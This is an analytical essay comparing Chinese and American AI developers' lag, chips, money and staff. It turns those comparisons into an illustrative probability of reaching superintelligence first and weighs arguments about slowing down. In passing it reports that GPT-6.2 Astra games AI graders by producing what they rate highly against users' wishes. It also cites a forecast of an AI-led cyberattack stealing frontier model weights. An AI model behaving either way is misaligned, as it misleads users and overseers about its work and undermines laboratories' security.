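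A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations said the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Capacity in China couldn't make up the difference. The same person estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027. The delay could be shorter if Moonshot's suppliers get licences or it finds a way to use several smaller sites.

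How late that would be depends on which releases count as major. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so a six-month schedule would put K4 in January 2027. But K2 and K3 were a year apart, so if only those count, a K4 in mid-2027 would be on time. Moonshot's internal estimate is evidently based on the shorter interval.

A six-month delay would matter a lot for Moonshot's chances as a contender. K3 was about five months behind the American frontier when it came out. If K4 is as good as Moonshot planned but arrives six months late, it will be about 11 months behind, barely within the one-year limit for a contender. The gap could be smaller if Moonshot uses the extra time to improve the model, or larger if it has to train a smaller one.

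Neither model seems to have come out since. VOA still described both as pending in early December, and the two companies' only new main models this autumn are the updates K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.4. VOA and KIberblick both draw on Reuters for the delays, so neither confirms them independently. The delays are plausible, because November has passed without GLM-5.5, but the reported cause for each company comes from a single source.

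### Frontier models built with other people's resources

These companies concentrate on frontier models more than the large groups do, but own less of what they need to build them. This worked well for several years. A start-up that rents chips doesn't have to spend years building data centres, and it can put nearly all its researchers on one model, while Alibaba's have to support an app, a cloud business and office software. Moonshot reached third place in the world about three and a half years after it was founded.

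Outsiders can take these resources away, and several did so in the same autumn. American developers made their models harder to copy, the US government restricted chip rentals, and investors became more cautious. According to 快科技, Chinese developers updated their models about every two months in the first half of the year but stopped keeping pace with American developers after September. They have continued to update existing models, but training a new flagship takes far more chips at once. Of the three companies, only DeepSeek has released a newly pretrained model since July, and that model is small.

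Huawei can't replace the lost chips quickly. Companies that ordered the Ascend 950DT in the past two months face a wait of about a year, until the second half of 2027. Moonshot is only now planning to approach Chinese chipmakers about training, so chips it orders from Huawei today would probably arrive too late for a Kimi K4 in mid-2027. DeepSeek and Z.ai have worked with Huawei for longer and may already have places in the queue.

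Large Chinese companies such as Tencent and Alibaba could help the start-ups, but they also compete with them. Both have invested in Moonshot, and Tencent was reported to be considering investing 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek. Both also run clouds that could rent chips to the start-ups. But when chips are scarce, Alibaba has to choose between supplying Moonshot and training the next Qwen, and its minority stake gives it only a weak reason to choose Moonshot.

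An assessor also shouldn't treat the three companies as independent chances for China, because at least two of them will suffer if BIS refuses most licences or Huawei's training systems prove unreliable. DeepSeek has the most to lose from a failure at Huawei, and Moonshot from a refusal of licences. The next few months should show which of the two chose the better source of computing power.

| | DeepSeek | Moonshot | Z.ai |
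|---|---|---|---|
| Latest main model | V4.1 Flash (September 2026, updated in October) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | GLM-5.4 (November 2026) |
| Latest measured lag | About 8 months (V4 Pro, April 2026) | 4.4 to 5.3 months (Kimi K3, July 2026) | About 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
| Dependence on others' models | Moderate to high; strong original research | Moderate to high; strong original research | Moderate to high; strong post-training |
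| Chips | Too few to serve users reliably; moving training to Huawei | Mostly rented abroad | Probably a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei, with some rented |
| Money | $7.4 billion raised in 2026 | $50 billion valuation; listing planned for early 2027 | Loss of 4.7 billion yuan in 2025; mainland listing planned |
| People | Planned in June to at least double every department | Founder worked at Google and Meta | Close ties to Tsinghua University |
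| Next flagship | V5, reportedly to be trained on Ascend chips in 2027 | Kimi K4, possibly around mid-2027 | GLM-5.5, possibly in early 2027 or later |
| Most useful missing evidence | A completed large training run on Ascend chips | Whether its overseas suppliers get licences | An independent test of GLM-5.5 |

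## The same assessment applied to American developers

If a weakness counts against a Chinese company, it should also count against an American one. The table applies the five questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model in November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Muse Wonder | Grok 4.7 |
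| Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | 62 | 65 | 60 | 50 or less (October) | 50 or less (October) |
| Arena score for front-end coding | 1,761 | 1,822 | 1,769 | 1,723 | 1,639 |
| Dependence on others' models | Low | Low | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Evidence about chips | GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $169 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, together with Meta | See Google | Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
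| Money | About $105 billion in annualised revenue, together with Anthropic | Raised over $80 billion in November | Advertising profits | Advertising profits | Could pay for the Grok 4 run |
| People | Lost its researcher Yao Shunyu to Tencent | About 20 times DeepSeek's staff at the end of 2025 | Lost Wu Yonghui to ByteDance | Half its superintelligence laboratory came from China, by a leaked list | No comparable figure |

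The index scores come from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The Arena (formerly LMArena) scores, reported in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), are for 23 to 29 November, except Meta's, which is two weeks older.

Google, Meta and xAI get "unknown" for dependence, under the same rule applied to ByteDance and Tencent. Anthropic's published counts are for Chinese developers, so they can't show whether these three companies also trained on Claude's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic get "low" because they have been in the lead, although each could still learn from the other.

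Google's lag on the Artificial Analysis index, measured the same way as the Chinese companies' lags, is one day. Gemini 4 Carbon came out on 10 November with a score of 60, the day after Fable 5.2 became the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's lag is eight days.

Google is more than one day behind on GDPx, a harder test from SemiAnalysis with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and AI research. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 had already scored 12% when the test launched on 1 November.

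### When the better model comes from the poorer company

Ranking developers by their models' scores would have put Z.ai above Google in June, even though Z.ai's 2025 revenue was a tiny fraction of what Google's parent company spends on data centres. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51, 11 points more than GLM-5.1, a model of the same size. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 50, according to LeMagIT's *GLM 5.2*.

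Google's resources were a better guide to its later position than its models were in June. By late November, Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 60 on the rebuilt index, the best Chinese model had scored 47, and Z.ai's larger model was still delayed. Earlier in the year, SemiAnalysis had predicted the demise of Gemini, which Kan and colleagues now admit was wrong. An assessor who dropped Google in June because of its models would have made the same mistake.

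But more chips don't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, about 88 times as much as DeepSeek used for R1. The two models scored almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index (138.7 for Grok 3 and 139.3 for R1), and DeepSeek released R1 first. Resources are a better guide to whether a company can recover from a bad year than to how good its current model is.

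### Whether Chinese companies are ahead of Meta and xAI

Meta appears to be slightly ahead of the best Chinese companies on general questions. In Arena's general ranking for late November, Muse Wonder was fourth with 1,512 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the highest Chinese model, in 22nd place with 1,488. The difference in rank makes the gap look larger than it is. On Arena's scale, the odds that users prefer one model to another are

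odds = 10^(d / 400),

where d is the difference in points. A difference of 24 points means that users would choose Muse Wonder over Kimi K3 about 53% of the time. Even Gemini 4 Carbon, which was in first place, would win only about 56% of the time against Kimi K3.

In front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), Alibaba is level with Meta or slightly ahead. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max was ninth with 1,752 points, and the full version of Meta's Muse Wonder had 1,723 points two weeks earlier. Grok 4.7 was 29th, and users would prefer Qwen4-Max to it about 66% of the time. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Tencent also had models above Grok 4.7, although Tencent's lead was small enough to be due to chance.

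These are votes on which answer people like, so they are weak evidence of how well models solve very hard problems, but the other evidence is consistent with them. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October, no model from outside OpenAI and Anthropic scored more than 50, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Meta and xAI were therefore at most four points ahead of Moonshot. On GDPx, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have models above 10.1%.

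So the best Chinese companies are about as close to the frontier as Meta, and closer than xAI at coding. These results fit Gul's description of the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Anyone who calls xAI a contender must therefore be judging it more by its chips than its models. That is reasonable, because xAI trained Grok 4 with far more computing power than Moonshot can rent abroad without a licence. But the same assessor can't dismiss Moonshot or Alibaba for having weaker models. The case against them has to be that they may not get the chips for their next models. If a good model were enough to make Moonshot a contender, it would be enough for Meta too.

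MiniMax fares better under the same standard. It was on the watch list partly because the only outside evidence for it was how much developers used its models. In June, its M3 model scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro and one point above Moonshot's best model at the time. MiniMax now has the independent ranking it lacked, and the main doubt about it is its finances.

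### What outsiders can check

The leading American developers publish a system card, a long document about a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, with each major model. They also let outside bodies, including CAISI and UK AISI, test some models before release. Chinese developers rarely publish as much about safety. But each company writes its own system cards and can decide what to leave out.

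Chinese developers' published weights are better evidence in one way, because anyone can repeat a test later without the developer's permission. If an American company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer test it.

Alibaba's flagship, Qwen4-Max, has neither advantage. Its weights are closed, and Alibaba had published no technical report or model card when TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) described the launch. Alibaba measured the launch scores itself, using the model's highest effort setting. It did disclose that the model activates 71 billion parameters per token. Pretraining it on 30 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is at the bottom of the range estimated earlier.

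Financial evidence is also uneven. Z.ai and MiniMax file audited accounts, while OpenAI's revenue figures are unaudited. Anthropic will have to publish regular accounts now that it is listed. Google's parent and Meta already do, but their accounts combine AI with their huge advertising businesses. No company in either country publishes a full count of the chips it uses for research.

Safety filters also complicate the assessment. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lost marks on GDPx because their filters blocked some tasks, so Kan and colleagues published a second ranking without computer security, biology and AI alignment. Customers need to know about the refusals, but the second ranking is a fairer measure of what a company can build. It does leave out three important fields.

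A model's effort setting, which controls how long it works on a question, can matter more than its developer's nationality. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at low effort and 58 at maximum, for ten times the cost. At low effort it would rank below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra also disappears at Fable's second-highest setting, where both score 62.

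### How unreleased models change the gap

In June, GLM-5.2 was five points behind Opus 4.8, the best American model on sale, which scored 56. It was nine points behind the best American model that outsiders had measured, Anthropic's Fable 5, which had scored 60 in combination with Opus 4.8 before being withdrawn. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that the Trump administration was still discussing how best to release Fable 5.

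Nine points was the better estimate of Anthropic's lead, because withdrawing Fable 5 didn't make the company less able to build it. The model was back in the rankings by July.

The lag in months has the same problem. thezvi's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. That estimate depends on ignoring Anthropic's Mythos models and the use of Claude's answers in training, and on counting from public release dates. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since February, almost four months before GLM-5.2 came out, and GLM-5.2 still didn't match it.

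Some restricted models imply a much smaller hidden lead. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to organisations it has verified, as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards for computer security and biology. It therefore shouldn't change an estimate of Anthropic's lead in mathematics. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Public scores may thus understate the American lead in computer security even when they are accurate for other subjects.

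Chinese companies may have hidden models too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that they had very good ones and that Americans were arrogant to assume otherwise, but he did not identify any. A large hidden Chinese lead seems unlikely because these companies are short of chips and tend to release models quickly. ByteDance is harder to judge because outsiders know little about even its released language models.

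### Different questions for each country

People who assess American companies usually ask how much research their AI does, what safety rules they follow and whether they should slow down. For Chinese companies, the usual questions are about chips, copying and help from the state.

Qian examines six common arguments that China is catching up, including those based on its large number of engineers and its electricity supply. She thinks people often treat plans as achievements, resources as usable capabilities, and a few striking examples as typical of the whole country. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of what China consumes, and spare power can't make up for a shortage of chips.

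The same mistakes are possible when assessing American companies. xAI's training runs are a resource, and Grok 3 is an example of how little a resource can add. A promise to automate research is a plan, whether OpenAI or Alibaba makes it.

The same caution applies to the laboratories' figures for AI-led research. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Also in September, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to help with more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

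If these figures are right, AI already does a substantial part of the work of building its successors. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and models can be poor judges. thezvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. Claude may not have the same fault, but a rating by people outside Anthropic would be much better evidence.

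No Chinese company appears to have published an equivalent percentage. The closest evidence is narrower. Z.ai's agents build and check some of the company's training tasks, and Kimi K3 wrote a compiler for graphics chips. Alibaba's Eddie Wu has claimed progress on models that design experiments, but he gave no number. The Chinese share is probably lower than Anthropic's because the models are weaker and chips are scarcer, but an assessor should record it as unknown rather than zero. GDPx could help because it has a category for AI that improves AI and has tested at least one Chinese company's model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

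The questions usually asked about China are also useful for assessing American companies. The state affects them too, as the argument over releasing Fable 5 showed. They also depend on foreign talent. According to Qian, researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025.

Qian estimates that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, while Damien Ma says salaries in China are now fairly close to those in Silicon Valley. They may be describing different groups of researchers. DeepSeek's small staff is less of a handicap than it looks, because with a twentieth of Anthropic's people it would need only a twentieth of the chips to have as many per person.

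### Rules for a fair comparison

Both companies' results should be from the same date. Google was a point behind Z.ai in June and far ahead by November, so comparing one company's June score with the other's November score could put either company ahead.

Scores for Chinese and American models should come from the same version of the same test, with similar effort settings and the same treatment of refusals. In June, Axios reported that Stanford's AI Index suggested Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality. It also reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Without knowing which tests and models each claim was based on, an assessor can't tell whether the two conflict.

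The same standard of proof should also apply to American developers. Anthropic's 26% figure and Alibaba's "meaningful progress" are both company claims, but Anthropic's is more useful because it is specific enough to check.

The assessor should estimate separately how much unreleased models add to the lag, and report that estimate beside the measured lag. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before launching it, and ChinaTalk guesses that the delay for American developers in general is two months. Adding a delay of between six weeks and two months would increase Z.ai's six-month lag in June to about seven and a half to eight months. The assessor should use the adjusted lag to judge who might build superintelligence first, but not to judge which model a customer can use today. The adjustment should be smaller for a Chinese company that also holds models back, though nobody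 outside ByteDance knows how much smaller it should be for that company.

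## Turning a company's position into a probability

To turn an adjusted lag of seven or eight months into a probability, an assessor has to judge whether the lag will grow or shrink before anyone builds superintelligence, and what could let a company that is behind take the lead. Published forecasts help somewhat, but few are about superintelligence.

### What the published forecasts are about

At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. He called even 20% "already very optimistic", according to Liu in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned at the same meeting that the gap "may be widening". The evidence since then is mixed. Kimi K3's lag in July was shorter than the Chinese average, but by late November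 the best Chinese model was a long way behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

Tencent's Yao Shunyu thought China could catch up in that time but was less sure that it could lead, because he saw plenty of talent but too few people willing to take risks on new approaches. Colville (2026), in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*, reports that Tang was more hopeful, because he thought the chip shortage might force discoveries in efficiency and younger developers were more willing to take risks.

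Lin's forecast is about a Chinese company having a better model than OpenAI and Anthropic. A company could manage that for a month without ever building superintelligence. But a company that builds superintelligence first must have passed both of them by then, so anyone who accepts Lin's figure should also put the chance of a Chinese company building superintelligence first within those years below 20%.

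Chinese forecasts about superintelligence are rarer and mostly give no odds for any company. Colville reports that in November 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AI would not surpass humans for "a very long time". Ten months later, he told customers that Qwen was advancing toward superintelligence. The two statements are compatible because a company can advance toward a distant goal, so a stated ambition implies little about dates.

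The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades this a hit because Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's web-development ranking in July, but notes that the lead was not overall or lasting. State of AI had written before the grading that the result should cover broad ability, not just a narrow subtask. The prediction failed by that standard, so the wording of each prediction matters as well as its grade when using the report's record as evidence.

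Questions on betting sites are precise, but they are mostly about leaderboards. Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* stood at 8% in May 2026, but the answer depends only on Arena scores. On Kalshi, traders can bet on which company will lead LiveBench's coding ranking on 31 December. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that in August nobody was bidding on DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu. At the time, the fifth-placed model was Abacus.AI's adaptation of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Abacus.AI had no contract on Kalshi, so a model that Moonshot pretrained could have won without anyone's bet paying out.

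Questions about AGI are more relevant. *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a question on the play-money site Manifold, listed no Chinese company in November 2025. Traders gave 10% to all unlisted companies together and 9% to governments, so they put the chance of a Chinese company being first at roughly 10% or less. Metaculus, a forecasting site, asks how long superintelligence will take after a weak form of AGI. In October 2025 the median answer was 32.8 months, with a range from nine months to more than 11 years. That forecast isn't specific to any country, but it helps in estimating what happens to a company's lag between weak AGI and superintelligence.

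### Why the lag alone does not give the odds

Suppose a Chinese company is seven months behind when the leader's own AI doubles the speed of the leader's research. Over the next seven months, the leader does work that used to take 14 months. The Chinese company, still working at the old pace, needs 14 months to cover the same ground, so its lag has doubled even though it hasn't slowed down.

More generally, if the lag was L months when the leader changed speed, and the leader has worked at s times its old speed for t months since then, a follower that keeps to the old speed has a lag of

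lag = L + (s − 1) × t.

If a company starts seven months behind and the leader's speed doubles, then after five months the lag passes 12 months. A company well within the limit for a contender today would therefore fall outside it if the leader took more than five months to reach superintelligence.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about this summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. Doubling the speed of research would still be a large change. Even if the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" took no time, and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. At that speed, the lag would take more than 14 months to grow from seven months to 12. But if even this modest acceleration lasted for the 32.8 months in the Metaculus forecast, the lag would grow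 to about 18 months.

These calculations assume that the follower never speeds up, which is probably wrong. If the acceleration comes from having a model good enough to do research, the follower should speed up too once its own model reaches that level. Its progress would then repeat the leader's with a constant lag of seven months. In practice the follower would probably speed up less than the leader did, because AI researchers and their experiments need chips.

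In the opposite case, the lag shrinks. The leader's discoveries spread through publications, departing staff and the behaviour of its models, so the follower doesn't have to repeat the research. Meanwhile, each improvement may be harder for the leader than the last. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the one before. If the leader slowed to half its old speed while the follower kept its pace, a seven-month lag would fall to four months within six months.

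The same measured lag could therefore become a year and a half or almost nothing by the time it matters, depending mainly on how much of the leader's acceleration the follower can share.

### How a Chinese company could be first

A company only has to keep its lag short to build superintelligence within a year of the first developer, but it can be first only if something eliminates that lag.

A long American slowdown could let a Chinese company take the lead. If American companies stopped improving their models, a Chinese company seven months behind would catch up in seven months at its present speed. If it could only work half as fast without new American models to learn from, it would need 14 months. It would then have to move ahead with no one to follow. The slowdown would also have to include every leading American company. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that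 while Anthropic was delaying its next model this autumn, Google released four models. A company that slows down alone is more likely to lose its lead to another American company than to a Chinese one.

A new method that needs much less computing power would help a company short of chips. Recorded Future, a security firm, wrote in 2025 that algorithmic breakthroughs could significantly affect whether American or Chinese models are more competitive before 2030. But a Chinese company is not especially likely to make one. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect developers with few chips to find better methods faster than those with many. The company would also have to keep the method secret from competitors with far more chips, so the method would help most if it were discovered very shortly before superintelligence.

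Enough Chinese-made chips would be a more durable advantage, but they will take years to produce, so their value depends on when superintelligence arrives. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. Huawei and its suppliers probably can't close the gap in chips by 2028, but by 2045 the present shortages of memory and chipmaking machines may be irrelevant. Someone who expects superintelligence late should therefore give Chinese companies better odds than someone who expects it soon.

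A company could also obtain a stolen copy of a leading model. At four bits per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The State of AI Report's open predictions for 2027 include an AI-led cyberattack that steals the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading laboratory. A company with a stolen model would match the leader's model for a time, but it would probably start to fall behind again because it would not have the leader's chips. If the stolen model were already superintelligent, the company could be second within days but not first. Theft therefore raises a company's chance of following within a year more than its chance of being first.

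The remaining route is for the state to combine the companies' resources.

### A state-led merger

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes such a merger around a leading Chinese company called DeepCent. In mid-2026, the Chinese government nationalises AI research, brings the best researchers into a group led by DeepCent, and sends most new chips to one enormous site. DeepCent also gets the stolen weights of the leading American model. It still stays behind in the version where the American company doesn't slow down.

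No merger like this was publicly known to have happened by December 2026. According to Brookings, the government mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and robots, which is easier to achieve with many competing suppliers. Qian notes that Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with each other. Forecasters thought nationalisation was unlikely in any country. On Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, they gave a 12% chance in late 2024 that the group would belong to a nationalised organisation, though only 69 people had answered.

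Some evidence points the other way. Beijing already influences which companies get foreign chips. Liu cites a Reuters report that Beijing had given DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent conditional approval to buy some H200s. The national AI fund reportedly has a vote at DeepSeek. A government with this much influence could order companies to cooperate soon after deciding that superintelligence was close. It might also start by making companies lend their chips to one large training run, which would be much less disruptive than merging the companies.

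Pooling would make the most difference to chips. Suppose one company has a quarter of China's computing power and then gets the rest. At the growth rates used earlier to convert computing power into time, having four times as much is equivalent to about six months of progress, which would remove most of a seven-month lag. If only half of the combined chips could do the work, because the others were serving customers or couldn't be linked together, the gain would be about three months.

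Even a complete merger might not give China the largest project. If American computing power is 16 times China's and five companies share it equally, each has about three times as much as the merged Chinese project. Pooling would also be a one-time gain, while the American companies keep adding chips. Chinese researchers could stop repeating each other's pretraining runs, but moving people and rewriting software would take months. A merger would also reduce the number of independent attempts, and a planner choosing a national champion in 2023 would probably have passed over DeepSeek. The American government could respond by merging American companies' projects.

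### An illustrative probability tree

The tree below is illustrative. Nobody has measured its inputs, and another assessor could reasonably choose different ones. The tree assumes that someone builds superintelligence, and divides the ways this could happen into three situations. A company that gets there first also counts as "within a year".

| Situation | Chance of this situation | Chance that a Chinese company is first | Chance that a Chinese company is within a year |
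|---|---|---|---|
| The leader pulls away: AI speeds up American research much more than Chinese research | 40% | 1% | 10% |
| The race continues much as now | 40% | 4% | 50% |
| An upset: one of the five routes removes most of the lag | 20% | 25% | 80% |
| All three combined | 100% | 7% | 40% |

Each figure in the bottom row is the chance of each situation times the chance of the result in that situation, added up over the three situations. For being first, that is 0.4 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% + 0.2 × 25%, or 7%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from upsets.

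The 50% in the middle row is the hardest number to choose. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei saying that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which would support a higher figure. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without American help, which supports a lower figure because defences against distillation and the rule on rented chips are reducing that help. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic expects an American lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 if the United States closes the remaining loopholes. If that happened, few Chinese companies would still be contenders. Anthropic was arguing for closing the loopholes, so its forecast deserves somewhat less weight.

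The last step is to divide these chances among companies. Only one company can be first, so the companies' shares of the 7% must add up to 100%, including a share for any developer not on the list. Shares of the chance of finishing within a year can add up to more than 100%, because several companies can do so. Suppose a strong company gets 30% of the chance of being first, and finishes within a year in half of the cases where any Chinese company does. Its chance of being first is then about 2%, and its chance of finishing within a year is 20%.

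Both results are conditional on someone building superintelligence. An assessor who thinks there is a 50% chance of that by 2040 should halve them to get the company's chances by then.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time for the same company. If that input is the chance of an upset or of the leader pulling away, the chance that the race continues as now also changes, so that the three still add up to 100%.

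| Input | Range tried | Company is first | Company is within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | – | 2.1% | 20% |
| Chance that the leader pulls away | 20% to 60% | 2.3% to 1.9% | 24% to 16% |
| Chance of an upset | 10% to 40% | 1.5% to 3.4% | 19% to 23% |
| Chance that a Chinese company is within a year if the race continues as now | 25% to 75% | 2.1% | 15% to 25% |
| Chance that a Chinese company is first after an upset | 10% to 50% | 1.2% to 3.6% | 20% |
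| The company's share of the Chinese chances | 10% to 50% (first); 20% to 80% (within a year) | 0.7% to 3.5% | 8% to 32% |

The company's share makes the largest difference in both columns, so evidence that distinguishes one Chinese company from another, such as a secure chip supply or a completed large training run, is more useful for this kind of forecast than another estimate of the national lag. Another input could matter more if its range were wider, so an assessor should test the inputs they are least sure of over the widest ranges.

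Apart from the share, the two columns depend on different things. The chance of being first depends mostly on rare events and how a Chinese company could use them. The chance of finishing within a year depends more on whether Chinese companies can keep following in ordinary conditions, so news about export licences should change it much more than the chance of being first.

For example, suppose the company rents most of its chips abroad, and the American government refuses most licences for rented chips. An assessor might lower the chance in the middle row from 50% to 35%, and the company's share of the "within a year" chance from 50% to 30%. The company's chance of finishing within a year would fall from 20% to about 10%. The assessor has to make both changes together, because the same decision causes both.

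None of the inputs is accurate enough to justify a figure like 2.1%. In a final assessment, it would be better to write "about 2%, and probably between 0.5% and 5%" and give the reasons for each input. A reader who disagrees with one input can then replace it and recalculate the probability.

### What the answer implies for slowing down

Amodei argues that America can slow AI development only as far as its lead allows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to slow development while keeping the lead large by restricting chips and protecting models against theft and unauthorised distillation.

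The delays Amodei has imposed so far are short compared with a seven-month lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to help with research on future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Researchers could keep working with older models during that time. But if a company trained two new generations a year, 90-day waits would affect up to six months of each year, and the lost time could add up.

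*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down and says that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agrees with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. But how much of the lead American companies would lose depends on the form the slowdown takes. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the safety rules people were proposing in late 2025 would set American companies back 1% or 2%. If that means 2% of their computing power, they would lose about three days at the growth rates used earlier. If they gave up half of their computing power, they would lose a little over three months.

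ChinaTalk goes further and argues that the United States could probably regulate on its own without losing its lead. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead. Holding finished models back for longer might not, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from them. If distillation and similar help speed Chinese companies up by about six months, a six-month delay would roughly cancel that gain. This is plausible, but it depends on American companies continuing to improve their models in private, so it does little to address worries about the research itself. *America First*, a Substack essay, suggests reducing the uncertainty by measuring how much of each foreign release depends on what American models have already made public.

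Qian objects that no lead would feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, none had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. She thinks the fear of China comes less from measured capability than from other supposed Chinese advantages, such as talent, electricity and data, so a longer measured Chinese lag doesn't remove it. "Get ahead first" could then become a permanent argument against regulation. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last.

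Qian is right that people can always use a condition to justify waiting if nobody will put a number on it. Amodei's narrower point still stands, since a country two years ahead can delay longer without losing its lead than one two months ahead. Supporters of his position could answer her by stating in advance how large a lead they want, which test should measure it, and how much slowing it would permit. Amodei also wants cooperation with China, and trying to widen the lead could make that harder. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

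The illustrative tree can at least help quantify the dispute. If an American slowdown raised the chance of an upset from 20% to 40%, the chance that a Chinese company is first would rise from 7% to about 11%. Someone who thinks the extra time would reduce the risk of losing control of AI by much more than four percentage points should probably accept that increase, but not someone who thinks the time would achieve little or that a Chinese lead would be nearly as dangerous as losing control.
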